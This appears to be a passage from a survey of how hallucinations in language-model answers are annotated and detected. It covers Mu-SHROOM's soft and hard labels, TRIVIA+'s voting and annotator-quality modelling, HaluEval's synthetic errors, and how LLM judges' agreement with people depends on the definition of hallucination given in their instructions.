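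### Mu-SHROOM's soft and hard labels

In FaithBench, an individual annotator can label a statement borderline, while in Mu-SHROOM, text is borderline when annotators split on whether it is hallucinated. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ran Mu-SHROOM, described in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, as a competition to find hallucinated spans in answers from 38 open models in 14 languages.

The organizers picked Wikipedia pages, wrote a factual question that each page could answer, and had models answer it without seeing the page. They generated several answers per question and kept one that was fluent and relevant and appeared to contain a hallucination, so the collection doesn't measure how often models hallucinate.

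At least three people labelled each answer, using only Wikipedia to check it. Their instructions were to highlight the fewest characters that someone would have to change or delete to make the answer correct, and to concentrate on content words such as nouns and verbs. The organizers turned the highlights into two labels for each character:

- The soft label is the share of annotators who marked it.
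- The hard label is "hallucinated" if more than half of them did.

Suppose a model writes, "Thomas Telford designed the Forth Bridge, which opened in May 1890." The bridge actually opened in March of that year. Five annotators mark the sentence as follows:

| Words | Marked by | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Telford | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | Hallucinated |
| designed | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | Not hallucinated |
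| the Forth Bridge, which opened in | 0 of 5 | 0 | Not hallucinated |
| May | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | Hallucinated |
| 1890 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | Not hallucinated |

The competition compared detectors with the hard labels by a measure called intersection over union (IoU). If *M* is the text that the majority marked and *D* is the text that the detector marked, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|D \cap M|}{|D \cup M|}$$

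Mu-SHROOM calculates IoU using characters, but this example uses words to keep it short. A detector that marks "Thomas Telford" and "May 1890" shares three words with the majority, out of four that either marked, so its IoU is 0.75.

The other measure is Spearman's rank correlation between the soft labels and the detector's probabilities. It is 1 if the detector ranks the words in the same order as the annotators. The detector above gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so its correlation is 0.85. If it instead gave "Thomas Telford" a probability of 1, "May" 0.8, "1890" 0.6, "designed" 0.3 and everything else 0, its correlation would rise to 0.99. Its IoU would stay at 0.75, because any probability above 0.5 counts as a mark.

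### Agreement and results by language

Vázquez and colleagues measured agreement between annotators as the average soft label over all text that at least one of them marked. In the example, this is (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 5, or 0.64. The table gives the agreement on each language's test set and the winning system's two scores. 43 teams took part.

| Language | Annotator agreement | Winner's IoU | Winner's correlation |
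|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| French | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Catalan | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Finnish | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Swedish | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Arabic | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Farsi | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Basque | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| German | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Czech | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
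| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| English | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Agreement was low in English, Spanish and Chinese partly because of how it was calculated. Most languages had three annotators, while Spanish had six, Chinese up to six and English up to 12. A word that only one person marks contributes 0.33 to the average when there are three annotators and 0.08 when there are 12. Agreement rose when the organizers recalculated it with smaller groups of annotators, but this explained only part of the difference.

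Working conditions also differed. In most languages, the same three people labelled every answer after a briefing session. The English and Chinese annotators had no briefing, and each labelled only about 20 answers. These differences can't be the whole explanation either, because the Spanish annotators were briefed.

The organizers ranked systems by IoU. The system that won in Spanish would have lost under a ranking by correlation, because its probabilities had almost no correlation with the annotators' votes.

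Detectors did somewhat better on answers that annotators agreed on more. Within each language, the correlation between agreement on an answer and a system's IoU was between 0.16 and 0.37, so disagreement accounts for only part of the difficulty. Access to evidence seems to have mattered more. A randomly chosen entry that retrieved documents had a 70% chance of a higher IoU than a randomly chosen entry that did not. Even the top teams missed at least 20% of the hallucinated spans.

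### Rewriting answers instead of marking them

Some disagreement may arise because people who mark spans never have to write the correct answer. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 40 people correct the 150 Chinese test answers from Mu-SHROOM in a word processor that tracked their changes. Four people rewrote each answer, two with Google and two with GPT-4o connected to a search tool. The researchers counted any text a person deleted as hallucinated.

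The table gives the average number of tokens per answer that count as hallucinated, depending on how many of the annotators must agree.

| Agreement required | Marking spans | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

Agreement was also higher, at 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for marking. Agreement here is the share of annotator pairs that treated a token the same way, averaged over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers.

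Rewriting can fix labeling errors, as it did for one answer about the films of Andrei Konchalovsky, in which a model inserted nonsense such as "18% White" after a title. Everyone who rewrote the answer deleted the nonsense, but some of the original annotators had left parts of it unmarked. The original majority label also covered part of the word "producer", although Konchalovsky is a producer.

However, the larger token counts do not necessarily mean that people found more errors. Another model named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the Palme d'Or. One participant changed the title to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. All of the deleted sentence counts as hallucinated, even though *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or. Someone who followed Mu-SHROOM's instruction to mark as little as possible might have marked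 much less.

Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting keeps annotators more focused. Their experiment can't isolate that effect, because the new participants also had different instructions and better search tools. Four people are also more likely to agree completely than six, which exaggerates the gap in the table's last row.

The agreement scores also call for caution because they are not corrected for chance, and the score for marking, 0.462, is suspiciously low. For groups of three to six people, the lowest possible score is 0.33 to 0.40, which occurs when they split as evenly as possible on every token. A score of 0.462 would therefore mean near-maximal disagreement throughout the answers, even though all annotators should have agreed on the many tokens that nobody marked. The researchers may have left those tokens out of the calculation.

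The choice between Google and GPT-4o made no significant difference to how much people deleted, but their background did. Participants from outside computer science deleted about a quarter more than those within it. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the participants from outside the field had studied the humanities and knew more about the history and art in the questions.

### How the task and instructions affect agreement

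Annotators can agree almost perfectly when they have a verified answer to compare with. In *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a competition on Arabic question answering, two annotators judged 14,059 answers from 17 models against checked reference answers and supporting evidence. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each model.

One question is when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and the model answers "In 1945". According to the reference answer, he graduated from the University of Damascus that year. The reply counts as hallucinated because it doesn't correct the university. Without the reference, annotators might have disagreed, with some accepting the reply because the year is correct.

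The instructions settled other likely disputes in advance. Under them, a fabricated claim that a model presents as fact is a hallucination, but a wrong answer that expresses doubt is an ordinary error. The annotators also made only one decision per answer. Kappa for whole answers and Mu-SHROOM's character overlap are different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show a difference in annotator quality.

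The competition's second dataset shows the effect of finer labels more directly, because all the labels apply to the same texts. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.92 on whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 on the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 on the detailed type. Detection was still hard despite this high agreement. The rules banned retrieval, and the best systems reached an AUROC of about 0.77 on new questions.

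Readers need details like these to interpret an agreement score, and many studies leave them out. Schmidtová and colleagues checked their 64 human evaluations for ten key items, and only eight included all ten. The annotators' pay was missing from 37, the interface from 34, the skills required from 19, the guidelines from 18 and the number of annotators from 11. Only 22 described any form of quality control, such as a pilot study or training.

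A published definition can also be too vague to apply. One scale in the survey defined a score of 0 as "no stuff that is not factual" and a score of 1 as any incorrect content or gibberish. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether either score fits a benign addition or a rounded number.

### Removing disagreement or keeping it

One view is that each statement has a correct label and that disagreement means someone got it wrong. More votes and better annotators should then improve the labels. Chen and colleagues, for example, dropped their weakest annotators and collected extra labels when the first two people disagreed. Bao and colleagues took the low agreement in FaithBench's first round as a sign that even experienced people can miss hallucinations, which gives this view some support.

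The opposing view is that some text has no single correct label. Schmidtová and colleagues argue that low agreement can reflect ambiguity in the task, and they ask reviewers not to reject papers for low agreement if the researchers took proper care. In the tests for *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for tracing unsupported claims, alpha fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator reported being uncertain. The paper suggests publishing the distribution of labels alongside the single label.

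Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found many mislabelled and ambiguous items in fact-checking benchmarks. They had four language models check 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, then inspected 344 items on which a model had given a plausible argument against the human label. They judged 117 of these mislabelled and 159 ambiguous, and found the model wrong on the other 68. Mislabelled items thus made up at least 6.7% of the whole set and ambiguous ones at least 9.1%. The true shares could be higher, because nobody inspected the remaining items.

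Ambiguity most often came from incomplete or indirect information in the source, such as a document that gives only part of a person's name. It also came from vague wording, specialized knowledge or rounding. After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck, a small specialized detector, dropped from second place to fifth. The method may explain some of that drop, because language models chose which labels people re-examined, and the detectors that overtook MiniCheck were similar language models.

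Better definitions can remove some of the ambiguity. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, call FaithBench's "benign" and "questionable" too subjective and report labelling errors in both. They replace them with two labels:

- **Out-Dependent:** the document *D* does not support the sentence *s* by itself, but does when combined with outside knowledge *E*. In symbols, *D* ⊭ *s* and *E* ∪ *D* ⊨ *s*.
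- **Ambiguous:** the sentence has several readings that would receive different labels.

One source document mentions that Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963, and a summary of it states that he won the Masters Tournament. This follows only if the reader knows that the tournament's winner receives a green jacket, so the sentence is Out-Dependent, and the annotator must cite a web page that supplies the missing fact. Another summary describes a factory as "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". This sentence is Ambiguous because the source supports it if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move.

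Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences this way, many of them from new summaries by GPT-5 and other models. About 9% of sentences were Out-Dependent on average across the models, while about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinated. A benchmark's hallucination rate could therefore depend more on whether it counts outside knowledge as support than on the number of clear errors. FaithBench's "benign" label was meant to record whether a reader would welcome the added information, but the new label does not.

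A soft label records the share of annotators who marked a word, but not why they disagreed. In the Forth Bridge sentence, "May" is wrong, and the two annotators who left it unmarked missed an error. With "designed", the annotators disagreed about where to end the span. If one more person had missed the wrong month, both words would have had a soft label of 0.4, and neither would have been marked as a hallucination in the hard labels. Notes like FaithBench's could help readers distinguish the two cases.

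## Long documents and imperfect annotators: TRIVIA+

Annotators can also agree on a wrong label, and neither a soft label nor an agreement score will reveal the mistake. TRIVIA+ contains 3,224 answers to questions about supplied texts. Chen and colleagues measured their annotators' accuracy as well as their agreement, so we can roughly estimate how often they agreed on a wrong label. The source texts are up to 94,000 characters long, and about half are longer than the longest one in RAGTruth's question-answering part.

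The questions and texts come from five existing datasets covering web searches, trivia, Wikipedia, medical papers on COVID-19, and paragraphs that require counting or arithmetic. A large commercial model from 2024, which the team cannot name for legal reasons, answered the questions. The team kept the questions where the model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference answer, expecting these answers to contain more hallucinations. Two smaller models, Gemma-7B and Mixtral 8x7B, then answered the same questions.

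Low word overlap was a weak sign of error here, as it was in *The Illusion of Progress*. The commercial model's answers were unfaithful 18.4% of the time, compared with 41.2% for Gemma and 42.6% for Mixtral. The overall share, 35%, depends on how the team picked the questions, so it shouldn't be read as a normal error rate.

The filter may also have removed subtle errors, since an answer that repeats most of the reference and gets one detail wrong would score above 0.1. Chen and colleagues compared answers scoring below 0.01 with those scoring between 0.01 and 0.1, and found that the AUROC of three detectors differed by at most about 0.05 between the two groups. This comparison can't show how detectors would do on answers above 0.1.

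### Labelling and voting

Annotators gave each sentence of an answer one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source supports the sentence | Faithful |
| Contradicted | The source conflicts with it | Unfaithful |
| Not Mentioned | The source neither confirms nor refutes it | Unfaithful |
| Supplementary | A remark that doesn't bear on the question, such as a note that the answer is based on the article | Faithful |

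The instructions covered several hard cases. One answer describes Pete Docter as the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar, but the article doesn't mention his job. The sentence is labelled Not Mentioned, because annotators could look up general terms but not facts about particular people, events or dates. Another answer gives a share price for 8 August 2024, but the source page is dated 1 August, so the sentence is labelled Contradicted. An answer that repeats a mistake in its source is labelled Supported, so TRIVIA+ measures only whether answers are faithful to their sources.

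Eighteen fluent English speakers went through two rounds of training while the researchers audited their work. By the end, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.46 on cases with three independent votes. The researchers suspect the long source texts made the task especially hard.

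To make up for individual mistakes, the team collected several votes on each sentence. For the first third of the data, the number of votes depended on disagreement:

1. Two people labelled the sentence. If they agreed, their label stood.
2. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it.
3. If fewer than three of the four then agreed, another two people did, for a total of six votes.

The team then dropped several weak annotators. Three of the remaining annotators labelled each item in the other two thirds of the data, and their majority vote determined the label.

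### How much agreement is worth

Suppose that each annotator makes a two-way judgement, faithful or unfaithful, and is right 77% of the time independently of everyone else. Two annotators are then both right on 59.3% of sentences and both wrong on 5.3%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.77^2}{0.77^2 + 0.23^2} = \frac{0.593}{0.646} \approx 0.92$$

The measured accuracy of agreed labels was 89%, so they were wrong 11% of the time instead of the expected 8%. With four labels, the gap between measured and expected accuracy is probably wider, because two annotators who are both wrong can pick different wrong labels and so disagree. If mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong labels, agreed labels would be right 97% of the time. Real annotators probably confuse some labels more than others, so the expected accuracy would be between 92% and 97%.

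The gap suggests that annotators tended to make the same mistakes. Some sentences may be harder for everyone, so this doesn't have to mean that annotators misread the instructions. If they were right 93% of the time on an easy half of the sentences and 61% of the time on a hard half, their average would still be 77%, and the two-way labels they agreed on would be right 89% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the published accuracy figures are approximate and the paper doesn't give the number of labels behind them.

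Shared mistakes make voting less useful. In the first round, a sentence got no further votes if the first two annotators agreed. If those agreed labels were 89% accurate, about one in nine would be wrong and would stay uncorrected. A majority of three independent annotators, each 77% accurate, would be right 87% of the time. If half the sentences were easy and half hard, the majority would be right 82% of the time, and on the hard half three votes would raise accuracy only from 61% to 66%. Dropping weak annotators should have improved on these figures, but Chen and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the final labels.

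### Finding weak annotators without an answer key

The team used a statistical model from medicine to decide which annotators to drop. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. In a typical use, several anaesthetists rate the same patients' health, and the model estimates both each patient's true condition and each anaesthetist's accuracy.

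The model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody sees. Each annotator has a table of error rates, giving the probability of each label they might choose for each true label. One person might miss many contradictions but rarely accuse a sound sentence, while another does the opposite. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label videos by how engaged the people in them looked, describes it as a loop:

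1. Estimate the most likely label for each item from everyone's votes.
2. Treat these labels as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule is met, such as a set number of rounds.

Step 3 uses the formula

$$\Pr(\text{true label} = k \mid \text{votes}) \ \propto\ \pi_k \prod_{j} \theta_{j,k,y_j}$$

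Here π<sub>k</sub> is the share of items whose true label is *k*, and θ is the probability that annotator *j* votes *y<sub>j</sub>* on such an item.

Suppose that 35% of sentences are unfaithful. Annotator A flags 90% of the unfaithful sentences and 5% of the faithful ones. B and C are weaker and each flag 60% of the unfaithful sentences and 30% of the faithful ones. Now suppose A flags a sentence that B and C pass. The probability that a sentence is unfaithful and gets these votes is 0.35 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.050. The probability that it is faithful and gets them is 0.65 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.016. The sentence therefore has a 0.050 / 0.066, or about 76%, chance of being unfaithful, although a majority vote would pass it. Chen and colleagues used the model only to remove annotators and kept majority votes for the labels, so their method would still label this sentence faithful if B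 and C both stayed in the pool.

The model's main assumption is that annotators' votes are independent once the true label is fixed, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. The accuracy figures for TRIVIA+ suggest that this assumption doesn't hold in that dataset. If B and C regularly miss the same subtle errors, their agreement can inflate the model's estimates of their accuracy and make A, who catches the errors, appear to raise too many false alarms, which could lead the team to remove a careful annotator.

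Another problem is that, with small samples, the original fitting method often estimates an error rate of exactly 0 or 1, which is implausible for a person, as Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) note in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. Their software adds a weak starting assumption, roughly equal to eight earlier ratings at 60% accuracy. Someone who labelled all ten items of one type correctly would then get an estimated accuracy of about 82% on that type instead of 100%.

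### One unfaithful sentence decides the answer

The detectors in the paper judge whole answers, so the researchers gave each answer the most severe label among its sentences. Contradicted is the most severe, followed by Not Mentioned and then Supported. Their example is a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg. The source supports the dates and the description of the battle as a turning point. But the middle sentence says there were over 50,000 casualties, a number the source doesn't give, so the whole answer counts as unfaithful.

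This rule also adds up the annotators' mistakes. Suppose that the final votes wrongly mark 3% of faithful sentences as unfaithful. A fully faithful answer of ten sentences then gets the wrong label with probability

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26$$

The figure is 9% for three sentences and 46% for 20. This assumes that the mistakes are independent. If they cluster in a few difficult answers, fewer answers are affected.

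Missed errors have less effect on long answers, because an answer with several unfaithful sentences is still labelled unfaithful if the annotators catch one of them. The rule therefore tends to make models that write long answers look worse. Chen and colleagues planned to release the sentence labels too, so that other researchers can combine them differently.

### Errors written to order and natural errors

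Researchers can avoid much of this labelling work by having a model write errors on purpose. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and some background text, and asked it for a plausible but false answer. The prompts described four kinds of error: contradicting the text, misunderstanding the question, answering too generally or too specifically, and reasoning badly from the text. ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question using two styles of prompt, then picked the more convincing one. In one example, it answered "U.S. Highway 70" when the right answer was "U.S. Highway 60".

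Li and colleagues made 30,000 such examples for questions, dialogues and summaries. Labels based on what the model was told to write can be wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may not produce the error it was asked for, and that the supposedly sound examples may contain natural hallucinations.

They compared detectors on HaluEval's question-answering part, RAGTruth's answers and TRIVIA+. They trained Mistral-7B separately on each dataset's labels. They also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge with written instructions, and a "few-shot" version also saw three examples that the judge had previously got wrong. They ran SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against fresh samples, with three samples instead of 20. The table gives F1 scores. The last row is calculated from the share of hallucinated answers in each test, which was about 18% for RAGTruth, as inferred from the published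 scores.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth answers | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral-7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Few-shot LLM judge | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.692 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.614 |
| Flagging every answer | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

The trained detector was almost perfect on HaluEval's deliberately written errors and much worse on natural ones. Its AUROC was 0.999 on HaluEval, 0.871 on RAGTruth and 0.777 on TRIVIA+. F1 scores show the same contrast, but they are raised on HaluEval because half of its answers are hallucinated, a share that doesn't affect AUROC. The researchers used the test answers to choose the F1 thresholds for the trained detector and SelfCheckGPT, so those F1 scores are somewhat optimistic.

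On RAGTruth, SelfCheckGPT did little better than flagging every answer. It flagged about four in five answers, and only 21% of its flags matched the human labels. Some of the other flags may have been right, since RAGTruth's original labels omit many errors. On TRIVIA+, SelfCheckGPT with Claude had the highest AUROC of the detectors in the table, at 0.795.

The two natural datasets also contain different kinds of error. Most hallucinations in RAGTruth's answers are baseless additions. The published detection rates for TRIVIA+ are consistent with a test set containing 197 contradicted answers and only 27 whose worst label was Not Mentioned. A detector's scores on the two datasets could therefore be similar but reflect success at detecting different kinds of error.

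HaluEval is easy partly because its false answers are longer. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that they average 66 characters, compared with 14 for the correct answers. About 90% of the correct answers have fewer than 25 characters, but only 5% of the false ones do. On an even mix of correct and false answers, a rule that flags any answer of 25 characters or more would be right about 92% of the time, better than the LLM judge (82%) or SelfCheckGPT (87%) in the comparison above. The prompt told ChatGPT to add only about five words to the right answer, but that greatly lengthens an answer that is just a name or a number.

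*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) measured how similar each answer's wording was to the reference answer's. This similarity alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, but about 0.50, or chance, on RAGTruth and on HaluBench, a mixed set of questions. The result shows how much of a detector's score could come from wording alone, though the measure isn't a usable detector because it needs the reference answer.

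Their two best probes reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, which they treat as a test on natural errors, but HaluBench includes answers from HaluEval. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the words of the answers, without the sources, reached 0.842 on it. The probes may have picked up some of the same cues. Natural datasets have such cues too. On TRIVIA+, a detector using the paper's smallest set of attention features scored within 0.04 of the word-only classifier, though larger sets did better by more than 0.1.

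In dialogues, *HalluDial* (2024) also found that most language models detected induced hallucinations better than spontaneous ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) offers a partial counterexample. Its detector, trained on errors that a model had inserted into scientific peer reviews, found all 20 genuine errors that people had identified in 1,161 real reviews. But its false-alarm rate was 22.1%. If this rate applies to the reviews without errors, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of its flags were correct.

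In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) add a middle category, "semi-natural", for genuine model errors that researchers made more likely by choosing or changing the conditions. TRIVIA+ is close to this category because the team didn't tell the models to make mistakes, but did select questions on which it expected them.

### Longer sources

Every detector scored lower on TRIVIA+ answers with sources of more than 5,000 characters.

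| F1 by length of source | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 |
| LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| Few-shot LLM judge | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| Share of answers hallucinated | 40.0% | 36.6% | 27.8% |

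Part of the fall occurs because errors are rarer for long sources (last row), which lowers F1. If the LLM judge caught the same share of errors and raised false alarms at the same rate at every length, its F1 would still fall from about 0.73 on short sources to 0.64 on long ones. Its actual fall was about as large, so there is little sign that long sources made the judge worse. The same calculation predicts a fall of 0.08 for SelfCheckGPT with Claude and 0.09 for the trained detector. Their F1 fell by 0.23 and 0.22, so both seem to have done worse on long sources.

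Memory limits may have contributed. The researchers left the longest 16% of examples out of the trained detector's training data. ReDeEP, which uses a model's internal signals, ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the test answers, depending on the size of the model, and those answers got a default score of 0.5. ReDeEP's AUROC was about 0.60 on TRIVIA+, compared with 0.73 to 0.74 on all of RAGTruth's test responses.

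Hallucinations may be rarer with long sources because the questions differ. The counting and arithmetic questions mostly use short paragraphs, and half of their answers were unfaithful, compared with 14% of answers about COVID-19 papers. Annotators may also have missed more errors in long texts, which would have lowered both the measured hallucination rate and the detectors' measured precision.

### Testing detectors with wrong labels

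Chen and colleagues also made four sets of deliberately imperfect labels to find out how much bad labels matter:

- **Weak supervision:** a language model supplies the labels. It was right on 74.9% of answers.
- **Dissenting worker:** one or more annotators are picked at random, and their votes replace the final labels wherever they disagreed with them. This imitates poorly trained staff.
- **Dissenting label:** randomly chosen final labels give way to a vote that disagreed with them, which imitates poor quality control.
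- **Random flip:** randomly chosen labels are reversed, whether or not anyone disagreed.

In the last three sets, 15% of the labels were changed. The table shows the F1 scores of three detectors on the same test answers, measured against each set.

| Labels used for scoring | Few-shot LLM judge | SelfCheckGPT with Claude | Trained Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 0.692 | 0.675 | 0.663 |
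| Weak supervision | 0.929 | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.682 | 0.678 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting label | 0.636 | 0.644 | 0.612 |
| Random flip | 0.613 | 0.611 | 0.620 |

The few-shot judge scored 0.929 against the language model's labels and 0.692 against the human ones. The labelling model used the same written instructions as the plain LLM judge and had the same accuracy, so it was probably the same judge. If so, the 0.929 mostly shows that the judge gives the same verdicts with three examples as without them. Its mistakes count as correct whenever the labels contain the same mistakes.

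Labels from a language model can also change which detector looks best. SelfCheckGPT with Claude was slightly more accurate than the few-shot judge under human labels (75.7% to 73.8%), but the judge was far ahead under the language model's labels (93.0% to 74.7%). The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges would probably make fewer mistakes, but they could still score too high if a similar model supplied the labels.

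Using dissenting workers' labels barely changed the detectors' scores, while flipping labels at random lowered them all. The researchers suggest that people dissent mostly on hard answers, where detectors are often wrong too, so some of the changed labels match the detector's mistakes. Random flips also change labels on easy answers, where a detector is usually right, so its correct judgments are counted as wrong.

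Wrong labels had a smaller effect in training. When the researchers trained Mistral-7B on each imperfect set and scored it against the human labels, its F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. The few-shot judge's score hardly changed, since its prompt includes only three labelled examples. With 645 test answers, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could be partly due to chance.

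## Language models as labellers of short answers

A detector can score too high when its labels come from a similar language model, as the few-shot judge did on TRIVIA+. Researchers use such labels anyway because human ones are slow and expensive to collect. To train and test their max-pooling probe, Fujikawa and Sato had GPT-5 mini label about 151,000 answers from three models by comparing them with reference answers. Checking each answer once, at one a minute, would take a person about 2,500 hours and cost about $63,000 at the $25 an hour that RAGTruth's annotators earned.

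*CHORD* (2026), which presents a recent detector, uses an LLM judge because counting shared words, though even cheaper, makes more mistakes. The judge sorts answers into correct, hallucinated and abstaining. The final labels group abstentions with correct answers, so "I don't know" doesn't count as an error. This grouping could also make a detector look better than it is, because abstentions are easy to recognize from their wording.

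Valjakka and colleagues tested whether LLM judges label short answers the same way people do. They found that agreement depended largely on how the judge's instructions defined a hallucination.

### One answer under two rules

Each question in a short-answer test comes with a brief reference answer, such as "1890", instead of a source document. This answer serves as the *R* in the first section's rules for faithfulness and factual correctness. The faithfulness rule flags any claim that the reference doesn't support, while the factual-correctness rule flags only claims that contradict the reference or get a specific detail wrong, such as a name, date or number.

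Suppose a model is asked "When did the Forth Bridge open?", and the reference answer is "1890". The model replies, "In 1890, to a design by John Fowler and Benjamin Baker." The reference supports the year but doesn't mention the designers, so the faithfulness rule flags the answer. The factual-correctness rule doesn't flag it, because the claim about the designers is true and doesn't contradict the reference.

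| Answer | Faithfulness rule | Factual-correctness rule |
|---|---|---|
| In 1890 | Sound | Sound |
| In 1890, to a design by John Fowler and Benjamin Baker | Hallucinated | Sound |
| In 1890, to a design by Thomas Telford | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| In 1880 | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| I'm not sure | Sound | Sound |

The rules disagree only on the second answer, but chatty models often write answers like it. Valjakka and colleagues accept faithfulness as a sensible standard for summaries and RAG, where users often want to know about anything the documents don't support. They object to applying it by accident in a test of factual correctness. They think this has happened often, because many tests of detectors label answers only by comparing them with the reference.

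### The human labels

The researchers drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, which gave 900 question-answer pairs.

One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, first comparing each with the reference answer and then, if details remained unchecked, having the option to look them up on Wikipedia or the wider web. A vague or incomplete answer counted as hallucinated only if it contained something false. The annotator marked 401 answers as hallucinated, including 72% of the answers to HotpotQA questions and about 30% of the answers in each of the other sets.

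A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers. The two agreed on 271, for a kappa of 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88). Agreement was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 0.690.

### Changing the definition

Seven language models then judged the same answers under two main sets of instructions. The first defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and prohibited the use of outside knowledge. The second counted only contradictions and false specific details, and explicitly excluded correct details that the reference lacks.

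The table compares the judges with the primary annotator. The kappa values are averages over the three answering models, and the error counts are totals for all 900 answers. "Supported" refers to the first definition and "correct" to the second.

| Judge | Kappa, supported | Kappa, correct | False alarms, supported | False alarms, correct | Misses, supported | Misses, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
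| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.41 | 0.72 | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 0.65 | 172 | 65 | 50 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 181 | 51 | 61 | 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 278 | 95 | 48 | 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 | 0.33 | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |

The change was largest for GPT-5.4 on Mistral-7B's answers. Under the first definition, it flagged 297 of the 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator had passed. It agreed with the annotator on 52% of the answers, but chance alone would give 51%, so kappa was only 0.021. Under the second definition, agreement rose to 81% and kappa to 0.619. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa on the same answers barely changed, from 0.693 to 0.706.

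GPT-5.4 could have scored low under the first definition even if it judged well, because it was told to flag unsupported claims, and a full-sentence answer usually contains something that a reference of a few words doesn't support. Across all 900 answers, GPT-5.4 flagged 86% and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 49%. Claude probably read the definition more loosely and so came closer to the annotator, who was using the other rule. The researchers didn't collect human labels for faithfulness, so it's unclear which judge followed its instructions better.

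The second set of instructions was longer and included a series of yes-or-no questions, so the improvement could have come from the extra guidance. To test this, the researchers wrote a short and a structured set of instructions for each definition and ran GPT-5 mini with all four. The table gives the model's kappa with the annotator over the 900 answers.

| Definition | Short instructions | Structured instructions |
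|---|---|---|
| Supported by the reference | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factually correct | 0.714 | 0.739 |

The definition in the instructions affected agreement far more than their structure did. Adding structure to the faithfulness instructions made agreement worse, possibly because it led the judge to apply the wrong rule more consistently. A third set of instructions, with more special cases for factual correctness, did not consistently improve agreement.

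Even with better instructions, Llama-3-8B, the weakest judge, missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations in the real answers. It had passed a check on six simple examples of the second definition, as had all the other judges.

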